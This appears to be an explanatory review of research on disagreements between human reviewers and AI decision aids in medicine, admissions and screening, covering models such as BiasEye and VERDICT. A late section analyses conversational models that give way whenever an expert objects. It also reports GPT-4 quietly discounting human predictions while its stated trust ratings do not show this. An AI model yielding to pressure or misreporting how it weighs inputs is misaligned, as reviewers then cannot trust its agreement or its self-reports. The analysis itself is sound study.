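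In one mathematical model of these disagreements, each case has two features. One reveals the right answer and the other is noise, but nobody knows for certain which is which. The reviewer and the AI can each overlook a mark in either feature and misjudge which feature matters. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is healthy and the AI disagrees. If the AI shows her a mark in the feature she considers decisive, she changes her mind however skilled she is, because in this model nobody sees marks that aren't there.

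If the mark is in the other feature, she has to ask whose judgement is better. Suppose the doctor and the AI both see that the left side of a scan is clear and the right side has a shadow. The doctor considers the left side decisive, and she is right about such questions 80% of the time. The AI considers the right side decisive, and it is right 70% of the time. If disease and harmless shadows are equally common and the two judgements are independent, the odds that the AI is right are

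(0.2 × 0.7) : (0.8 × 0.3) = 14 : 24, or about 37%

The doctor should keep her verdict. If the AI were right about such questions 90% of the time, the odds would be 18 to 8 in the AI's favor, or about 69%, and she should change it. An interface that points at the shadow doesn't help in either case, because she has already seen it. She needs to know how often she and the AI have each been right about shadows like this one.

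This may explain why radiologists in earlier fieldwork, cited by Li and colleagues, relied on AI more for lung cancer than for breast imaging. Lung nodules mostly just need to be noticed, while breast images are harder to interpret. The theory also fits the London breast-screening study, where panels dismissed 24 cancers despite seeing correctly placed boxes. But many of the London boxes marked harmless tissue, which violates the theory's assumption that marks are always real. The theory's conclusion still holds if false marks are rare, but it reverses if the AI and the doctor never overlook a mark and sometimes see one that isn't there.

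Hiding the AI's reasons can make it more persuasive. Suppose the doctor would put the chance of disease at 90% after an attention difference and 37% after a comprehension difference, and that the two are equally common. If she sees only the AI's verdict, her estimate is the average, about 64%, so she always follows the AI and is right 64% of the time. If she also sees the reasons, she follows the AI only after attention differences. She is right in 90% of those cases and 63% of the others, or about 77% overall.

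An interface that increases agreement can therefore lead to worse decisions. Li and colleagues find a theoretical exception for people who reject good advice in order to look competent. Hiding the AI's reasons may then improve decisions, since following the AI no longer looks like an admission of poor judgement. In the loan experiment, whether showing evaluators the rationale helped or hurt depended on how much else they knew about the applicant.

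In this model, the AI's reasons can also matter when the two verdicts agree. The AI may detect a mark in the feature the doctor considers decisive but ignore it because it treats the other feature as decisive. If the doctor overlooked the mark, both will call the patient healthy. Seeing the AI's evidence would change her mind, but an interface that shows evidence only when the verdicts differ would hide it from her.

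### A reviewer's own scores as the standard

A model can also help a reviewer notice when her own scores are inconsistent. *BiasEye* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns each reviewer's weights from the applications she has already scored. The program compares applicants in pairs and looks for weights that rank as many pairs as possible the way she did. For example, if she gave one applicant a 4 and another a 2, the weights should give the first a higher total. The program then uses these weights to predict a score for every applicant.

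The screen shows each applicant as two rings. The outer ring's colour shows the reviewer's score, and the inner ring's colour shows the model's prediction. The colour of the applicant's number shows whether the reviewer scored well above or well below the prediction. The reviewer can also see the ten factors that most influence the predictions, reopen the application and change her score.

Twenty people, half with screening experience, used the system to score 40 real applications to a master's programme. They gave separate scores for education, competitions, honours and other activities. In the first phase, one group had a side panel that compared each applicant with the others on 12 measures, such as university rank and number of publications. The other group could look up rankings online, but most of those who tried gave up after about 20 applications. In the second phase, both groups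 saw the predictions and had 20 minutes to revise their scores.

The group with the side panel made more revisions in the first phase and fewer in the second, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that these reviewers had noticed their inconsistencies earlier. Their scores for strong applicants were also more alike. The study had no correct answers to compare the scores with, so it is unclear whether the revisions were improvements. Reviewers who look at the same charts may give similar scores just because the charts draw attention to the same facts. Since everyone saw the predictions in the second phase, the study also can't separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of a second look.

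The participants chose which of their own scores the program should learn from. Thirteen of 19 left out roughly their first five to ten applicants, because they thought they had been too strict or too lenient at the start. One participant trained the program on everyone, then retrained it using only the applicants on whom it had agreed with him. As expected, more of his scores then matched the predictions, because he had removed the examples that didn't fit. Reviewers who do this could hide their own inconsistencies from themselves.

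BiasEye is useful mainly for finding noise in a reviewer's scores, such as standards that drift over a long afternoon. It would not catch a reviewer who consistently undervalues the same kind of applicant, because it would learn to predict those low scores. It can also flag a justified score. Its predictions don't use recommendation letters, so a high score for an applicant with an ordinary record and a remarkable letter would look like a mistake.

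### A colleague who may see it differently

A reviewer who doubts a model's verdict may want to hear the best case against it. In *Doubting AI Predictions*, De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022) propose a program that suggests which colleague to ask. They assume the model learned from experts' past verdicts and try two ways of finding someone likely to disagree with it.

A program can find an expert likely to disagree with an AI recommendation in two ways. One is to train a separate model of each expert and choose the expert whose predicted verdict is furthest from the recommendation. The other uses a single model trained on everyone's verdicts. For each expert, the program calculates how the model's prediction would change if that person's past verdicts had counted slightly more in training. Suppose the model gives a case a 70% probability of approval. If giving more weight to Dr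 A's verdicts would raise this figure and giving more weight to Dr B's would lower it, the program recommends asking Dr B. If nobody's verdicts would lower it, the program can indicate that no second opinion is needed.

The researchers tested both methods on 98 colposcopies, which are magnified images of the cervix. Six physicians had judged the quality of each image and disagreed on 66% of them. In 72% of those disputed cases, the single-model method picked a physician who disagreed with the AI, compared with 64% for the separate models. The single-model method also spread the requests more evenly among the physicians.

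Nobody has yet shown that such recommendations improve decisions, and reviewers could easily misread the dissent they produce. Suppose five of the six physicians would agree with the model about an image. A colleague chosen at random would disagree one time in six, so a program that found the dissenter 72% of the time would make the case look far more controversial than it is. The reviewer should pay attention to the colleague's reasons but give little weight to his disagreement itself. To find out how common his view is, she would have to ask someone chosen at random.

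### Cues and uncertainty instead of a verdict

Some designs give the reviewer information to reason with and leave the decision to her. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied this approach in the treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment is a different task from screening, but intensive-care doctors have a similar problem with AI advice. They often find it redundant in easy cases and of little use in hard ones.

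For each patient, the researchers' program finds the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database and uses them to produce eight kinds of cue. Some describe the case, for example by showing which features are most unusual compared with similar patients. Others show the risk of death or of needing another drug, how that risk differed between treatments, and what other doctors did. Only one of the eight is a recommendation. The researchers combined the cues into seven interfaces, one of which only recommended a treatment.

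Twenty-five physicians thought aloud as they planned treatment for four complicated patients, using a different AI interface for each of three patients and no AI for the other. Some of the interfaces' cues helped physicians resolve contradictions in the record or consider alternatives, while others led them to prefer a particular plan. Physicians valued a cue more when it concerned a part of the decision where they wanted help, suited their current goals and added to what they knew.

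The study had only five or six decisions for each combination of interface and patient tested, so it can show how doctors used the cues but not whether they treated patients better. Some cues could also mislead doctors. Sicker patients tend to get stronger drugs, so a high death rate among similar patients who received a drug does not show that the drug was harmful. If an interface gives no recommendation, the hospital has no disagreements between doctor and model to study, unless the program saves a verdict that the doctor never sees.

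Another approach is to show the model's verdict with a warning about when to disregard it. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a mammography study that Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented at a 2026 radiology conference. Their system divides cases into three zones: one where the AI's positive result is reliable, one where its negative result is reliable, and one where the system advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement.

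| | Without AI | Standard AI | AI with the three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% (93% in the article's summary) |
| Cleared women who had no cancer | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The idea makes sense given the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where the AI's intermediate predictions did harm and its confident negative ones helped. But the idea was tested on an unusual mix of patients. A third of the women cleared without AI had cancer, which implies that roughly half of all the cases were cancers. In the London study, about 1% of cleared women had cancer.

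The gain in sensitivity may also have come with more false alarms. Bahl found no significant difference in specificity or in overall ability to separate women with cancer from women without it. But if the study was small, readers could have become more willing to recall women whether or not they had cancer, without the extra false alarms reaching statistical significance. Bahl calls for larger studies of readers and tests in more varied populations.

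### Revising, standing by a verdict or calling it ambiguous

All these designs eventually leave the reviewer to choose between her verdict and the model's. A third option is to record that both are defensible. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) used this option in an evaluation of VERDICT, a system that checks whether patients are eligible for clinical trials.

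VERDICT uses a language model to translate a trial's rules and the patient's record into formal logic, and a separate program then works out whether the patient qualifies. It shows the evidence it used, the values it assumed where the record lacked information, and the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. A clinician who compared its explanations with those of another system preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases and rated the other three as ties.

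The structured re-review checked the study's answer key, which came from the majority vote of five AI judges. A clinician first gave her verdict on 32 patient-trial pairs without seeing the judges' votes, and disagreed with the majority on 15. For each of those 15, she saw her verdict, the majority verdict, the judges' reasoning and up to three explanations that supported the majority. She could revise her verdict, stand by it or mark the case as ambiguous, and had to give a one-line reason.

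The clinician marked ten cases as ambiguous, revised four to match the majority and stood by one. Her reasons show that the ambiguous cases were mainly about how to treat missing information. For example, if a trial requires normal kidney function and the patient's record doesn't mention the kidneys, a strict reading excludes the patient, but the AI judges' reading lets staff check at the screening visit, which the clinician also considered acceptable. A screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons would have recorded the ten cases as separate disagreements about patients. One written policy on missing information could settle many such disputes.

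The third option makes agreement harder to summarise. The clinician and the judges initially agreed on 17 of the 32 cases (53%). After the re-review they clearly agreed on 21 (66%). The paper reports 81%, counting each ambiguous case as half an agreement, and 97%, counting each as a full one. The researchers also picked an unusually large share of difficult cases, so none of these rates is typical.

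All four of the clinician's revisions moved towards the majority, but she had seen only arguments for that side. A fairer review would also show her the best argument for her original verdict, perhaps written by a colleague who agreed with it. The study had only one clinician and used synthetic patient records, so it is better evidence that the third option is informative than that it improves decisions.

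The paper also tested whether ordinary language models give reasons that a reviewer could act on. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record to remove the obstacles the model had named, then ran the model again. The best system changed its decision in 65% of cases and another in 49%, although about a fifth of the edits may have been faulty. So a model may still reject a patient after a clinician corrects the facts it cited.

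VERDICT's logic guarantees that removing the stated obstacles will reverse its decision, but only if the language model translated the documents correctly. On a second set of 363 cases, VERDICT disagreed with the official answers 59 times. Ten of these disagreements came from mistranslation and 31 from missing information.

### Which gaps deserve a person's time

No organisation can ask for a careful re-review of every gap. Picking the largest gaps seems natural, but Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, show why it can waste effort. They consider an AI that scores every factor in a case and a person who has time to check only a few. Under a simple linear model, the value of checking one factor is

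(effect of the person's judgement on the outcome)² × (variance of the part of that judgement that the AI cannot predict)

This equals the reduction in the average squared error of the final prediction, and it doesn't depend on the size of the gap. In this invented example, a recruiter can check one factor for each applicant, and the parts of her judgement that the AI can't predict are unrelated across factors.

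| Factor | Average gap between AI and recruiter | Standard deviation of the unpredictable part | Effect of one point on the overall score | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2² × 0.5² = 1 |
| Layout of the CV | 2.4 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2² × 3² = 0.36 |
| Technical skill | 1.6 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5² × 2² = 9 |

The AI's scores differ most from the recruiter's on writing, where the AI always gives about three points more than she would. The employer can correct this by subtracting three points, without asking her. The gap for layout is unpredictable but hardly affects the overall score. The recruiter should therefore check technical skill, even though it has the smallest gap.

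Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. They predicted each paper's average review score from AI ratings of ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, plus human judgements on a few of them. With the AI ratings alone, one version of the predictor was off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on the three aspects the rule selected reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as using human judgements on all ten (0.481).

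When the budget allowed only two aspects, choosing those with the largest expected disagreement gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the rule did, about as bad as choosing at random. Choosing only by how strongly an aspect affected the outcome also did badly, so both parts of the formula matter.

The test used old reviews rather than live reviewers. A language model extracted the human judgements from the same reviews that supplied the scores to predict, which probably made the results look too good. The rule also chose the same three aspects for every paper: originality, significance and whether the evidence supported the claims. A fixed list would have worked equally well, so the rule's practical contribution was to find that list.

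It never chose ethics, which fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed. A factor that rarely matters has little variance, even if it decides the few cases where it does matter. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that people always check certain factors, such as safety and legal compliance, and review a random sample of cases in full. They also advise asking for the person's judgement before showing the AI's reasons.

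In screening, a better prediction is useful only if it could change the decision, so the rule should also take this into account. In the example, learning the recruiter's view of an applicant's technical skill typically moves the overall score by about three points. That could easily change the decision for someone two points below the interview threshold, but would almost never change it for someone 20 points below.

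### Models that give way and models that discount people

A reviewer can also argue with a conversational model. This is useful if she gives it new information, but a model that changes its verdict whenever an expert objects erases the information in their disagreement. The final record then shows two matching verdicts, although the model's only repeats the reviewer's.

If a model gives way most of the time when an expert objects, its agreement is also very weak evidence that the expert is right. Suppose an expert and a model disagree about 100 cases, and the model is right about 60. After the expert objects, the model gives way in 90% of the cases where it was wrong and 60% of those where it was right. That is 36 cases of each kind, so the model was wrong in half of the cases where it gave way, compared with 40% of all 100.

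| | Model gives way | Model keeps its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model was right at first | 36 | 24 |
| Expert was right at first | 36 | 4 |

The expert is right only half the time when the model switches to her answer, so the switch should not reassure her much. When the model keeps its verdict, she should take the case to arbitration, because the model is right in 24 of 28 such cases (86%). An organisation that stores only the final answers could not calculate either figure.

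The organisation should therefore save the model's first verdict before the expert starts discussing the case with it, and keep new facts separate from objections. If the expert mentions that a patient takes blood thinners, staff can add this to the file and run the model again in a fresh session, without her opinion. If the verdict changes, the disagreement probably arose because the model lacked that fact. If the verdict changes only when her objection is included, the new verdict just follows her opinion and provides no independent support for it.

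Models can also give human opinions too little weight. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) asked GPT-4 to combine two numerical predictions. Each was labelled as coming from a person or a machine-learning model, or had no label. They measured each prediction's weight by how close GPT-4's final answer was to it. If a person predicts 40, a machine-learning model predicts 60 and GPT-4 answers 52, the person's prediction has a weight of 40% and the machine-learning model's has a weight of 60%.

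The "human" label lowered a prediction's weight by about 1.5 percentage points when both sources had been inaccurate and 1.2 points when both had been accurate. The "machine learning" label made no significant difference. If the two predictions were 20 points apart, a 1.5-point change in weight would move the final answer by only 0.3 points. Feng and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 discounted human predictions more heavily than algorithmic ones after errors, but in their detailed results for inaccurate sources, an earlier error reduced the weight of both by about the same amount.

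The effect is small and comes from an older model on a general prediction task, so it is weak evidence about how current models treat a radiologist or a loan officer. The method is more useful than the effect size because it can detect a difference that a model's own trust ratings miss. When both sources had been inaccurate, GPT-4's ratings of how much it trusted each one did not reveal that it gave less weight to people. A hospital could run the same test by giving a model identical second opinions, labelling half as a radiologist's and half as another AI's, and measuring how much its verdict changes under each label.
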